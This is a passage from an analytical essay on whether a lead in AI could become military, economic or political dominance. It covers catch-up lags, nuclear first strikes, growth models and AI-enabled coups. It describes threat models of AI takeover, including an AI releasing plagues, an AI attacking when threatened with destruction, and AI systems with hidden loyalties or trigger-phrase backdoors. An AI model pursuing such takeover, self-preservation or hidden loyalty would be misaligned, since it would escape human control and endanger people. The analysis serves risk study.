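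All these figures describe abilities that a leader had released or at least announced, which makes them easier to copy. If a leader kept a system secret, its rivals would not have that help, and its window would begin when the system first worked, perhaps months before any release. Both effects would make the window longer than the measured lag. Catch-up time may also be longer than the lag, as it is in Gan's model.

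Past lags also give little warning of an unusually long lead. Epoch's 2025 method could measure only gaps that an open-weight model had already closed, so if a leader found something that nobody could copy, the average would not change. Under the later method, the lag would grow by one day per day, as it does between ordinary releases, and an unusual lead would take many months to become obvious.

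No benchmark measures the ability to do something decisive. A general index combines skills in mathematics, programming and science, but it doesn't show what score a model would need to be able to disable a rival. Two models five points apart might differ only in how often they solve hard puzzles, or one might be able to carry out an attack that the other cannot.

Cyber tests come closest, but they leave out most of what an attacker would face. The networks in AISI's July tests had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off an alarm. Work on real software gives a better idea of the damage a follower can do. Bogaart and colleagues report that GLM-5.3, which Epoch placed six to seven months behind, broke into six recent versions of Firefox for about $1,000 each. The model ran without human help in an isolated test and worked from security fixes that Firefox's developers had published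 but not yet sent to users. The researchers could not repeat this with Chrome.

Firefox has more than 200 million users, so a model well behind the frontier can already threaten a lot of people. But stealing files from a browser's users is very different from shutting down a competitor's data centres and keeping them shut. Estimating a leader's action time would require measuring how long a whole operation takes against people who notice and fight back, which none of these tests does.

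## Whether a lead can be turned into military dominance in time

Even if a developer's AI is far ahead of everyone else's, somebody still has to design a weapon, build it, test it, and get it to the people or machines that will use it. The action time *A* is the total time these steps take, and AI would shorten some of them much more than others.

Better AI should help most with design, which is mostly thinking. Building takes factories, materials and usually workers. Tests of engines and explosives can't run faster than the physics allows. Armed forces also have to train crews and rewrite plans before they can rely on anything new. Construction of the first Columbia-class submarine, part of the next generation of American nuclear forces, formally began in 2020 and should finish in 2031, according to *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025). The paper uses this example to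 show that defenders may be unable to change such slow systems before a rival's AI finds a way to defeat them. But an attacker who needs new hardware faces the same delays.

### Aschenbrenner's case for a decisive lead

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, thinks these delays would not save the side that is behind. In *Situational Awareness* (2024), he imagines billions of automated scientists and engineers making a century of military progress in less than a decade.

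Aschenbrenner's main comparison is the 1991 Gulf War, in which he puts the American-led coalition's technological lead at 20 to 30 years. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army, about as many troops and tanks as the coalition, and plenty of time to dig in. The ground war lasted 100 hours. The coalition lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost 20,000 to 50,000 people and over 3,000 tanks. He concludes that a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be just as decisive.

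If technology advances at ten times its usual pace, a lead of two or three years equals 20 to 30 years of ordinary progress, but a six-month lead equals only five. For a six-month lead to equal 20 years, progress would have to be 40 times as fast as usual, in weapons as well as in software.

Aschenbrenner argues that a lead of "mere months" might be enough for military dominance. In that time, AI might go from roughly human-level to substantially superhuman, and the first superhuman systems might be enough even before anyone deploys them widely. They might shut down older armed forces by hacking, threaten enemy leaders with small swarms of drones, or design new biological weapons. Hacking is the most plausible of these within a few months because it needs the least new equipment.

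The Gulf War is a poor guide to how quickly a lead in research can become a lead in finished weapons, because the coalition already had its guided bombs, stealth aircraft and better tank sights when the war began. The war does show how much a long lead in finished weapons is worth, but only against an opponent without nuclear weapons. Winning battles also does not always let the winner impose its will. Sam Winter-Levy, who studies AI and national security at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, pointed out in a 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours that the United States had clear technological dominance over its opponents in Vietnam and Afghanistan and lost both wars.

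Aschenbrenner accepts that "many frictions" could slow things down, but argues that the leader would not need godlike inventions. He thinks older armed forces would be hopelessly outclassed "within a matter of years", which is much easier to believe than the claim about months.

### Sotala on winning with a small edge

A leader might not need decades of progress in every field. Sotala argues in *Decisive Strategic Advantage without a Hard Takeoff (part 1)* that an AI could dominate without quickly becoming superhuman at everything. It would need one offensive ability that exceeds humanity's defences against it, and enough skill at other things to benefit from the attack. In his example, an AI is very good at biological warfare but only moderately good at logistics and production. It releases plagues, then uses drone factories it bought legally to take over what people have abandoned.

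Sotala thinks a small edge could be enough because attacking is often easier than defending. He cites the security writer Bruce Schneier, who says a defender has to succeed every time and an attacker only once. If a small edge is enough, it may not matter much whether self-improving AI soon hits diminishing returns.

But the attacker also has to survive its own attack. An AI that depends on human-run power plants can't kill the plants' operators unless it can replace them. One commenter on the essay, Vadim Kosoy, noted that this dependence will shrink as people automate more of their infrastructure. How much destruction an attacker can accept also depends on its goals. An AI that wants only to calculate digits of pi could accept the collapse of civilisation, while one that cares about people now alive would need gentler methods, which probably take more skill. Sotala adds that an AI in immediate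 danger of destruction might attack before it was sure it could rebuild.

Doing irreversible harm therefore takes much less than achieving Bostrom's decisive strategic advantage. A leader that wants to dominate the world has to defeat everyone who resists and then stay in control, while killing a very large number of people may take only one weapon. If the leader is an AI that doesn't need people, mass killing could lead to domination. A human group would live among the victims, and a plague could spread to its own members, so a narrow lead would help it threaten the world much more than rule it.

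Harm of this kind may not require a lead, since a follower that gets the same ability a year later could do the same damage. The political scientist James Fearon considers this a bigger danger than conquest. In his chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, RAND Corporation, 2025), he expects AI to spread weapons of mass destruction to terrorists and small groups sooner than it lets one great power defeat another.

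### Why a first strike has to be nearly perfect

Nuclear weapons are the main reason to doubt that a leader could dominate other great powers. A country with a secure second strike can absorb a nuclear attack and still destroy the attacker's cities. Winter-Levy notes that the American economy is about 15 times the size of Russia's, yet the United States can't force Russia to give way on the issues Russia cares about most. The United States and South Korea together have about 1,000 times North Korea's economic output and face the same difficulty. In such disputes, the advantage goes to the side willing to run the greater risk of nuclear war, which may be the weaker side.

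To remove this limit, a leader would have to destroy all of a rival's nuclear weapons at once, stop the order to retaliate from getting through, or shoot down whatever the rival launched. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) gives a simple formula for when a first strike pays. Let π be the chance that the strike prevents all retaliation, *D* the damage from retaliation if it doesn't, *I* the cost of the strike, and *V* the value of winning. If waiting keeps the peace and counts as zero, striking is better only when

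$$\pi V - (1-\pi)D - I > 0, \qquad \text{so} \qquad V > \frac{I + (1-\pi)D}{\pi}.$$

*I* is small compared with the loss of several cities, so it can be left out here. At a 50% chance of success, winning has to be worth more than the total damage from retaliation for an attempt to be worthwhile. At 90%, it has to be worth more than a ninth of that damage, and at 99%, more than about a hundredth.

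High values of π are very hard to reach because an attacker has to hit many targets. Suppose the rival has 100 submarines and mobile launchers, and the attacker has an independent 99% chance of destroying each. The chance of destroying them all is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 37%, so winning would have to be worth 1.7 times the damage. For a 90% chance of complete success, the attacker needs a 99.9% chance against each target. In reality the chances would not be independent, because a kind of decoy that fooled the attacker's sensors once might fool them everywhere. A strike that looked 99.9% certain against each target could therefore depend on a single untested assumption.

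The attacker can't test that assumption properly. As Winter-Levy explains, nobody can rehearse against the rival's real submarines or command networks, because the rehearsal might look like the start of a war. The attacker has to use models of them, which are only as accurate as its knowledge of closely guarded secrets. Nikita Lalwani, a former White House official who was interviewed with him, asks what a president would do if an AI system reported the location of all of China's nuclear weapons. The president would have to trust the system enough to launch hundreds or thousands of nuclear weapons.

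Experts disagree about whether a strike has to be perfect to be useful. Most academics who study deterrence think that destroying 90% of Russia's or China's arsenal would achieve little, since the remaining tenth would still devastate the United States. But American policy has long favoured "damage limitation", on the reasoning that losing two cities is much less bad than losing twenty. On that view, AI that made a strike much more effective, though still imperfect, could make American threats more credible. This would give the United States more influence in a crisis, but far less than complete domination.

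*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* argues that a race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI at least as capable as people at nearly all mental work, lacks the restraint of a nuclear standoff. The paper assumes that the winner would dominate the loser in every domain, so the loser could not retaliate. But the loser could retaliate if its nuclear weapons still worked on the day the winner got AGI, so the contrast with a nuclear standoff holds only if AI can defeat a nuclear deterrent.

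### Which parts of a deterrent AI might weaken

Aschenbrenner says a lead can be turned into military dominance in time. He expects better sensors to find submarines and mobile launchers, tiny drones to sabotage nuclear forces, and robot factories to build thousands of interceptors for each enemy missile. Winter-Levy and Lalwani examine each part of a nuclear deterrent and are much more doubtful.

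| Part of the deterrent | How AI might weaken it | What would still be difficult |
|---|---|---|
| Submarines | By combining faint signals from many sensors | The ocean is vast and noisy, and one missed submarine may carry as many as 200 warheads |
| Mobile launchers | By searching far more satellite images and intercepted signals than people can | Owners can hide launchers, move them often and build decoys |
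| Missiles that survive a first strike | By improving interceptors and telling warheads from decoys | Defenders have less than 30 minutes, and decoys cost less than interceptors |
| Command networks | By breaking into them and delaying orders | Networks have backups, some not digital, and some bunkers are 700 metres underground |

Mobile launchers look the most exposed, because AI is already good at finding patterns in huge amounts of data. Submarines look safer. Winter-Levy cites a study by Tom Stefanick, who expects them to remain a reliable deterrent for at least the next 20 years. But from the 1960s to the 1980s, the US Navy was fairly good at tracking Soviet submarines, which were noisier than American ones and had to pass through narrow straits to reach the open ocean. The Soviet Union was slow to adapt. Submarines could become vulnerable in this way again, although the American advantage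 never came close to allowing a complete first strike.

Command networks are the hardest to assess, because the state of their defences is secret and AI is quickly getting better at hacking. Winter-Levy thinks a cyberattack might give an attacker time to find submarines and launchers. But it might not stop retaliation. British submarine commanders carry a sealed letter from the prime minister, which may tell them to retaliate if they conclude Britain has been destroyed. The Soviet Union built a system to trigger retaliation automatically if the leadership appeared to be dead.

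Even a missile defence that stops 99% of missiles may not be enough against a nuclear attack. In Aschenbrenner's own example, Iran attacked Israel with 300 missiles and the defenders stopped 99% of them. If the three that got through had been nuclear, Israel could have lost three cities. According to Winter-Levy, the United States is considering a system that could cost about $3.5 trillion over 20 years and might stop North Korea's long-range missiles, but not an arsenal the size of Russia's.

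Many of the countermeasures are cheap and don't require advanced AI. A country can cover roads with netting, build fake launchers or drive the real ones faster. Fearon adds that a country facing a perfect missile shield could find other ways to deliver nuclear weapons. Other recent RAND work also favours the side that hides and adapts. Burdette (2026), in *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare*, recommends that the American military use AI to help it deceive opponents, field large numbers of weapons and withstand cyberattacks. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, recommend that the United States prepare to withstand and counter rivals' AI-enabled weapons rather than count on a lasting advantage from reaching AGI first.

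Fearon acknowledges a limit to these arguments. If AGI could brainwash or blackmail a country's leaders, he doesn't know what anyone could do about it, though he doubts that nuclear weapons would then be among the five most urgent problems. He thinks nobody can usefully discuss policy if we allow AGI any power consistent with physics. That is a fair complaint about method, but it doesn't show that such powers are impossible. Winter-Levy and Lalwani are more cautious about a very fast takeoff. For them, the important question is whether AI progress becomes a military advantage faster than threatened countries can adapt. If it does, even defences that would eventually work may come too late.

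Mistaken beliefs could also start a war. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) warn in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that fear of a first strike could make states quick to attack in a crisis, even if the feared strike would never have worked.

### Cheaper weapons as a slower way around deterrence

Deterrence could also weaken gradually if weapons became very cheap for one side. *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (Pimpale, 2026) argues that the obstacles to a successful first strike have been mainly financial. If a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor that stops it costs $10 million, the defender has to outspend the attacker ten to one. Pimpale expects AI to cut the leader's costs for military hardware by a factor of ten by the mid-2030s. If interceptors came to cost only $100,000, the leader could build them faster than a rival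 could afford new missiles.

The figures don't quite support this. A fall from $10 million to $100,000 is a factor of 100. A factor of ten would bring the interceptor down to $1 million, the same price as the missile. The richer side might win that contest, but not easily.

Even a tenfold cut in costs would take more than automating office work. In the accounts of two rocket companies that Pimpale uses, research and development takes 28% to 48% of spending, administration and sales 21% to 22%, and production 31% to 51%. If AI made everything but production free, total costs would fall by a factor of only two or three. To reach ten, production costs would also have to fall by 68% to 80%. Pimpale gives some reason to think they could fall a good deal, since much of the price of a specialised component pays for its design and testing. A satellite's star tracker, for example, can cost over $100,000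 but contain only a few thousand dollars' worth of parts.

The forecast could be right even if the example is too generous. But it describes a lead that lasts for years, during which the leader builds enormous satellite networks and missile defences that rivals can see. The rivals could expand their own arsenals, try to close the AI gap or seek a treaty. Pimpale thinks these responses may fail if the cost advantage is large enough, but a leader with only six months could not build the systems.

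### Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's doubts

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, accept that AGI may arrive soon but doubt that the first country to get it would gain a decisive strategic advantage. They question the idea that AI reaches some level at which it can defeat anything weaker. On a numbered scale of capability, a leader at level 30 might dominate a rival at level 15 but not one at level 29. The measured gaps of a few months between developers support their view, as does the speed with which others caught up after the large jumps in hacking ability in April 2026. But if AI research speeds up enough, a rival three months behind could be many levels behind. Sotala's argument is another reason for caution, because a small overall gap might hide a crucial difference in one skill.

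They also doubt that factories could turn better AI into weapons fast enough. They cite work by Jeffrey Ding and Allan Dafoe on earlier general-purpose technologies, which suggests that military strength depends mainly on having large numbers of important weapons. They also note that robotics has advanced slowly. This is their best argument that a lead of months would be too short. The argument is weaker if the lead lasts several years, because the leader would have time to build robots and factories, or to grow its economy until it could outspend everyone else.

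Rivals could meanwhile steal the leader's model. On a five-level security scale, people generally put AI companies at level two or three, and only level five would stop a top-priority operation by a well-resourced state. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think no quick fix would get a company to level four or five within a few months. However, a stolen model doesn't come with weapons. Theft matters most if the leader needs a long time to act. Spies could use the two years it might take to build an arsenal to get in, but they would have to be inside already if the leader needed only three weeks. The same applies to sabotage, another of Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's reasons.

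Their last reason concerns an intelligence explosion, which could create a large gap very quickly. They argue that it would also make people more likely to lose control of their AI, in which case no human group would hold the advantage. That is a good reason for a government not to race, but it shouldn't reassure anyone else, because the AI itself might still dominate them.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum don't consider any of this conclusive, and they lower their estimate of the benefits of racing only "modestly". That seems about right, because most of their reasons depend on *A*, the time the leader needs to act. Rivals have time to copy, steal, sabotage and adapt if the leader needs years, but most of these protections fail together if it needs only weeks.

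### A six-month lead and a production schedule

Suppose a leader gets a powerful new AI system on 1 January and its closest rival gets an equally good one on 1 July. The leader's system makes design ten times as fast, and building, testing and deployment twice as fast. The table compares four projects. The durations are invented, but the differences between software and large hardware programmes are realistic.

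| Project | Design, at the old pace | Building | Testing and deployment | Total at the old pace | Total with the new AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Break into a rival's computer networks | 10 months | none | 4 months | 14 months | 3 months |
| Search existing satellite images for hidden weapons | 10 months | none | 8 months | 18 months | 5 months |
| Field 100,000 new drones from existing factories | 10 months | 12 months | 10 months | 32 months | 12 months |
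| Build a national missile defence | 30 months | 80 months | 40 months | 150 months | 63 months |

The first two projects finish within the six months the rival needs to develop comparable AI. The drones take twelve months, and the missile defence takes over five years. Faster design would hardly help, since even instant design would save the drone project only one more month. To finish within six months, the leader would have to make everything after the design stage 4.4 times as fast as before for the drones and 40 times as fast for missile defence. If the rival needed twelve months to catch up, the drones would be ready just as it did.

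Slow production does not by itself destroy the leader's advantage. If the rival starts its own drone project on 1 July and works at the same speed, it gets its drones six months after the leader, so the leader would be the only one with the new drones during that time. But the rival would have had equally good AI for six months before the leader's drones were ready, and could have used that AI to prepare a defence.

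The rival might also build faster. Aschenbrenner points out that in the last decade China has added electricity capacity roughly equal to the United States' total, and he thinks it could outbuild the United States in the largest computing centres. If China were the rival and could build, test and deploy its drones in five months instead of eleven, it would have them on the same day as the leader.

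The projects that fit into six months are also the easiest to hide. Winter-Levy notes that rivals might not notice if the United States began using much better AI to analyse intelligence it already collects, but they would see it filling the ocean with sensors or building a huge missile defence. So *B*, the time until someone can block the action, may also be longer for software.

In six months, a leader could therefore use existing equipment to steal secrets, disrupt networks, find some of a rival's launchers and perhaps cripple a competing laboratory. A nuclear-armed rival would still have submarines at sea. Five months is also optimistic for satellite analysis if the purpose is a first strike. Winter-Levy expects armed forces to take much longer to test a new system and change their plans when a mistake could lead to the destruction of their own cities. An intelligence agency that only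 wants to know more about its rivals could start using the results much sooner.

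## When an economic lead feeds on itself

A missile defence that takes more than five years to build is of little use if a rival catches up in six months. A leader that pursues wealth instead of weapons may have more time. If AI makes one country's economy grow much faster than all the others, and the country keeps reinvesting its gains, its rivals' economies may end up too small to compete, even though it has attacked nobody.

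### How long it takes to pass half

Take an economy that produces a quarter of the world's output, as the United States does. AI lets it grow at 30% a year, while the rest of the world grows at 3%. The others start out producing three times as much, and the leader gains on them by a factor of 1.30/1.03 each year. It passes half of world output after

$$t = \frac{\ln 3}{\ln(1.30/1.03)} \approx 4.7 \text{ years}.$$

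It has 90% after 14 years and 99% after about 24.

The others have to keep growing at 3% all that time. If they learn to grow as fast as the leader, its share stops rising. The table shows where it stops for each head start.

| Head start before the others grow as fast | Leader's share if it grows 30% a year | Leader's share if it doubles every year |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 27% | 32% |
| 1 year | 30% | 39% |
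| 2 years | 35% | 56% |
| 5 years | 52% | 90% |

At 30% growth, a six-month head start is worth two percentage points. A short lead matters only if growth is much faster than that, or if the early gains keep the leader growing faster than its rivals after the head start ends.

### RAND's model of a compounding lead

In the RAND report *Decisive Economic Advantage*, Sytsma (2026) works out when early gains feed on themselves. Sytsma defines a decisive economic advantage as a situation in which economic feedback keeps widening the lead until the follower can no longer restore the balance in time. This is a weaker condition than Bostrom's, because a much richer country may still be unable to make others obey it.

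The model follows three gaps between two economies. The technology gap *x* measures how much better the leader's AI is, the deployment gap *z* how much more work it does across the economy, and the hardware gap *h* how much more capacity the leader has to run it. All three are logarithms of ratios, so zero means equality. After the head start has faded, they change as follows:

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = \lambda_x x + \beta \min(z,h)$$

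$$\frac{dz}{dt} = \lambda_z z + \rho x - \tau \max(z-h,\,0)$$

$$\frac{dh}{dt} = \lambda_h h + \mu y$$

Each λ is the rate at which a gap would grow or shrink by itself. A value of −0.14 means that the gap halves in about five years, as knowledge spreads and the follower invests. The other terms describe how the gaps affect each other. Using AI widely produces experience that improves it (β), and better AI is easier to deploy (ρ). The income gap *y* lets the leader buy more hardware (μ), while a shortage of hardware limits deployment (τ).

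If hardware is plentiful and both λ_x and λ_z are negative, the lead compounds when

$$\beta\rho > \lambda_x\lambda_z.$$

With both at −0.14, the right-hand side is 0.0196. If β and ρ are each 0.1, their product is 0.01, which is smaller, so the lead fades. If they are each 0.2, their product is 0.04, which is larger, so the lead grows even though knowledge keeps leaking to the follower.

When hardware is scarce, a different loop takes over. The leader spends its extra income on chips and data centres, which run more AI, which improves the technology and raises income again. If capital moves quickly to wherever it earns most, this loop compounds when βμ > λ_x(λ_h + μ). With λ_x and λ_h at −0.14 and μ at 0.05, β must exceed 0.25. A chip shortage can therefore protect the leader, because the follower can't afford to build the hardware it lacks.

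The lead also compounds whenever λ_x is positive, which means that better AI speeds up the leader's AI research more than diffusion helps the follower. This is how the model includes the software feedback loop.

### What the simulations found

Sytsma ran 4,000 simulations, each covering 20 years, and drew most of the parameters at random from wide ranges. The head start lasted between three months and two years. Investment responded quickly to higher productivity in half the runs and slowly in the other half.

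| Head start | Lead fades (fast / slow investment) | Leader becomes 100 times richer within 20 years (fast / slow investment) |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 20% / 24% | 46% / 39% |
| 6 months | 20% / 22% | 53% / 45% |
| 12 months | 21% / 20% | 57% / 46% |
| 24 months | 22% / 20% | 62% / 58% |

To open a hundredfold gap in 20 years, the leader must grow about 26 percentage points a year faster than the follower, nearly the same difference as in the example of 30% against 3%. If the leader then spent a tenth of its income on hardware, that spending would be ten times the size of the follower's whole economy.

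The length of the head start hardly affects whether the lead fades. That result is built into the model's linear equations, in which a small gap grows whenever a large one would. Sytsma acknowledges that if followers caught up faster from further behind, fewer leads would compound and the gaps would eventually stop growing. The model's head start also covers deployment and hardware, so three months of it is a bigger advantage than a three-month lead in AI models. Compounding can also be very slow; in the runs where the lead compounded without reaching a hundredfold gap, the leader was on average only about 30% richer after 20 years.

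The share of runs that end in a hundredfold gap depends heavily on the range assumed for λ_x. Sytsma drew it evenly from −0.30 to 0.50, so it was positive in about five-eighths of the runs, or roughly 2,500. Of these, 1,942 (78%) ended in a hundredfold gap. Only 82 of the other 1,500 or so did (about 5%), and the hardware loop was responsible for 80 of those. The upper limit of 0.50 rests partly on a guess that a quarter of the speed-up from automated AI research would stay out of rivals' reach. So the model is useful for showing what makes a lead compound, but the 40% to 60% in the table shouldn't be read as a forecast.

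Even the fast cases took years to reach a hundredfold gap. Sytsma's summary of *Decisive Economic Advantage* gives a median of about 10 years when AI improvement feeds on itself and about 14.5 years when it does not. With that feedback, some runs took only three years.

Sytsma also tested what happens if the follower responds once the leader is five times richer. The strongest response restricted the leader's chips, research and data centres together. It prevented 93% of the hundredfold gaps that arose without self-reinforcing AI, but only 12% of those that arose with it. Acting earlier raised the 12% to about 25%. Sytsma assumes that the follower can impose these restrictions, but a country with a fifth of the leader's income could do so only if it or its allies controlled something the leader needed.

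### Davidson's argument about outgrowing the world

Sytsma's leader has one rival. Tom Davidson's essay *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* considers a leader that faces everybody else.

Davidson starts from the idea that AI and robots would make growth accelerate. An economy that builds robots can turn its output into more workers, which today's economies can't do, and the new robots produce still more output. If two countries are on the same accelerating path and one has an economy 50% larger, the larger one is 14 years ahead at 3% growth. If it is still 14 years ahead when economies double every two years, it is seven doublings ahead, which makes it 128 times as large.

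As with Kokotajlo's two cars on the motorway, though, the lag stays at 14 years only if the follower learns nothing from the leader.

Trade also weakens the argument. Countries that trade with each other grow together, so if the United States cut itself off with 25% of world output, a bloc with the other 75% would outgrow it. The leader needs more than half of world output before it can cut itself off without falling behind. Davidson thinks the United States could plausibly reach that share, because Britain's share rose from 1% to 8% between 1500 and 1900, and a similar rise relative to everyone else would give the United States about 70%. But Britain's rise took four centuries, and an alliance could reach half sooner, since the United States, the European Union, Japan, Britain, Canada and Australia together already produce about that much. Its members would have to trust each other, though,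 because if 51 equal partners can leave 49 others behind, 26 of the 51 could later do the same to the remaining 25.

Davidson is most convinced by the objection that the technology would spread to other countries. Most of the world's workers and factories are outside the United States, so American AI companies would earn a lot by using their systems to direct, say, German workers in German factories. The first capable robots might then be built in Germany, where the government could tax them and they would build the next generation. To stop this, the US government would have to ban some of its own companies' most profitable sales. Davidson concludes that a leader probably could outgrow the rest of the world, but only with a large, well-coordinated effort to keep its technology at home. An American-led bloc might make that effort against authoritarian countries, or a small group might make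 it after a coup.

In the discussion under *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?*, Kokotajlo is more confident. He expects a country six months ahead in an intelligence explosion to control more than half of the output that matters for further growth before its rivals have comparable AI, provided nobody attacks or blockades it. Davidson agrees that this would be enough, but doubts that factories and robots can multiply that quickly.

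The same doubt applies to a single company. Davidson imagines one that owns $1 trillion of machinery and has nine months before others match its AI. The rest of the world has about $400 trillion, so the company's machinery would have to double every month to overtake it in time. If it doubled once a year, as Davidson estimated it would just after AGI, the company would need almost nine years to overtake everyone else, even if they built nothing. Davidson later decided that the company would have better AI by the end of a software explosion than this estimate assumed. That made overtaking the rest of the world seem more plausible, but Davidson would still bet against it.

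### How fast industry can grow

Many economists doubt that growth will come anywhere near 30%. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, treat the tasks that people still do as weak links that hold back the whole economy, much as such tasks can hold back AI research. They calculate that American growth would reach only 2.5% a year by 2075 if automation follows its historical pattern. If the whole economy starts to behave like the computer industry, growth would explode, but not until around 2060.

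Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) argues that Jones expects automation too late. It predicts growth of at least 30% by 2040, compared with 13% in Jones's fastest scenario. Much of the disagreement is therefore about when AI will be able to do the remaining tasks.

But some weak links may not matter in a contest over industrial power. Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, points out that an economy can build factories without automating its doctors or babysitters. Binder used American statistics on what 402 industries buy from each other to calculate how fast a fully automated economy could copy itself. With 2017 production methods, it would double about once a year, or in well under two years counting construction delays. Today's economy grows far more slowly, partly because about four-fifths of what it produces is consumed. There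 is little reason to build more factories without more people to work in them.

By this estimate, a country with a two-year head start would have four times its rival's production. But the country has to automate its economy first. Binder expects total production to take several years to double from today's level, and electricity generation to take about four years, so a two-year lead in AI could end before the fast growth begins.

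Robot factories show why the start is slow. Denain and Rivière (2026), in *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, estimate that the world made about 16,000 humanoid robots in 2025. Existing supplies of reducers, the precision gears in a robot's joints, would allow about 500,000 a year. Building a new factory takes six to nine months at best in China and more than two years in most Western countries, but converting a car plant can take as little as six months. If demand exploded at the end of 2027, they think production of 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030 is clearly achievable, and 5 to 10 million is plausible. Billions of people do physical work, so even ten million robots a year would replace few of them at first. These estimates assume human managers and engineers, and production could probably grow faster with much better AI.

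The country with the best AI also might not build the fastest. In *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Davidson and MacAskill discuss whether an authoritarian state could lose the race to AGI but still achieve industrial dominance. In a simulation in *Modeling AI-Driven Production and Competitiveness* (2025), the United States leads while AI assists workers, but China gains ground once AI agents work independently and their number matters more.

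### Who adopts AI and who can withhold inputs

A country doesn't have to develop AI to benefit from it. The *Anthropic Economic Index report* (2025) found that Singapore used AI 4.6 times as much as its population would predict, and Canada 2.9 times, though neither is home to the leading developers. Rich countries generally used more, which could widen the gap between rich and poor countries without putting any one country ahead of all the others. A leading country whose regulators, companies or voters resist automation might grow more slowly than the countries that buy its AI. Binder expects regulation to slow automation in some places but not to stop it everywhere, because any country that allowed robots would soon be much richer.

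Suppliers can also demand a share. The Dutch company ASML makes the extreme-ultraviolet machines that advanced chip factories need. Davidson argues that if a leader offered it a bad deal, ASML could wait six months and work with the runner-up. Kokotajlo replies that a company with superintelligent AI could buy ASML, steal its data, or pay its suppliers to help build a replacement. Davidson thinks that bypassing ASML would still take many months, since much of its knowledge is in people's heads or on computers with no internet connection. That delay could use up most of a six-month lead, but a leader several years ahead could withstand it. A leader with more than half of world output could even survive a complete break in trade, because it would still have more than half if everyone's output fell by two-thirds.

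### How long the technical lead has to last

The economic route needs a technical lead only until another advantage replaces it, while a military plan needs one that lasts the whole operation. In Sytsma's model, the head start lasts two years at most, and the hundredfold gap typically comes about a decade later. By then the follower might have equally good models, as DeepSeek briefly seemed to in 2025, but far fewer chips to run them on and far less money to buy more.

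A leader can also use a short lead to acquire things that rivals can't copy. Davidson suggests that the first company to automate AI research might attract enough investment to buy most of the world's AI chips, which would keep it ahead after others had learned its methods. Eventually, a leader could also acquire resources in space, where far more energy is available, since less than a billionth of the Sun's energy reaches the Earth. A country that had 90% of world output for a while might claim a similar share of the solar system and keep it after everyone else had caught up in technology.

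These later stages take years, and a country buying up chips and building robot factories across its land is easy to notice. Its rivals don't have to match its AI to respond. They can refuse to sell to it, tax its companies, or form a bloc of their own. Nuclear weapons would also still protect some of them. When Winter-Levy raised this, Davidson conceded that the essay had overlooked it. But he replied that such a large economic lead would also bring a technological lead, which would probably at some point let the leader remove its rivals' ability to retaliate. Removing that ability would be a separate military project with its own action time.

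## A small group acting from inside a company or government

Outgrowing the rest of the world takes years, and other countries can see it happening. A chief executive, general or head of state who only wants to control their own country may need much less time, since its army, factories and tax offices already exist. Colleagues, judges, soldiers and voters are best placed to stop them, so they need a technological lead over those people rather than over other countries.

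That lead can be long even when rival developers are close behind. Suppose two companies are seven weeks apart, and each uses a new model internally for 17 weeks before releasing it. The leader's executives are then 17 weeks ahead of any court or newspaper that relies on released models, and the rival's executives are ten weeks ahead of the same court or newspaper. The rival could lend the court its internal model, but it has no duty to and may not know that anything is wrong. In the inequality *A* < min(*M*, *B*), *M* is now the time until the people who would resist have comparable AI, and *B* is the time until they find out about the plan and stop it without comparable AI.

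### Why coups have needed so many people

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar make the best-known case for this danger in Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). Even dictators depend on soldiers to fight, officials to carry out orders and workers to keep the economy going, and any of them may refuse. More than 200 coups succeeded between 1950 and 2010, but very few in mature democracies, where soldiers are loyal to the institutions and expect other soldiers to be too.

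A coup doesn't need the support of most of the army. In the AXRP podcast interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Davidson draws on the political scientist Naunihal Singh, who argues that soldiers mostly want to avoid fighting each other and so join whichever side they expect to win. Plotters therefore try to make it look as if they have already won. A tenth of the army can carry out a coup if the rest never learn that most of them oppose it. The new rulers still need the country to function afterwards. Davidson mentions a military government in Ghana that became so unpopular that it eventually returned power to civilians.

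In an executive coup, an elected leader removes the checks on their own power one at a time, for example by filling the courts with loyalists. Venezuela went from a healthy democracy in the mid-twentieth century to an authoritarian state by 2020. This route also requires many supporters, who usually want a public justification for each step.

AI could make much of this cooperation unnecessary. A leader whose AI systems can do the work of soldiers, officials and workers doesn't have to persuade those people before a coup or keep them content after it.

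### Loyal machines in place of people

Forethought identifies three risk factors, all of which assume AI that outperforms the best human experts at tasks such as hacking, strategy and weapons design. The first is a workforce of AI systems that openly obey one person. Such a workforce could arise without anyone planning a coup. A company might train the AI systems that do its engineering to follow any legal instruction, because stricter ethical limits would slow the work down. An army under threat might rush to deploy robots that obey both the law and the head of state, without deciding which takes priority. Davidson told AXRP that current American law might allow the military to program its robots simply to obey the commander in chief.

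A good alternative rule is also hard to write. In a constitutional crisis, the authorities may disagree about what is legal, and an AI system that has to choose between them might choose badly. Armies may also prefer machines that follow orders.

The second risk factor is hidden loyalty, where an AI system appears to serve an institution but works for somebody else. The executives of a leading AI project are in the best position to arrange this, especially once AI does most of the project's research. Because each generation of systems helps to build the next, a loyalty that begins inside one company could eventually spread to the army's systems. Davidson thinks 10% of those systems might be enough if the other 90% did nothing during a crisis.

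Banerjee and Aarne (2026) judge in *AI Integrity* that present models lack the intelligence, agency and awareness of their situation to scheme on behalf of someone they secretly serve. Hidden loyalty of the kind that could support a coup is therefore still a prediction. Cruder tampering is already possible, such as training a model to misbehave when its input contains a particular phrase.

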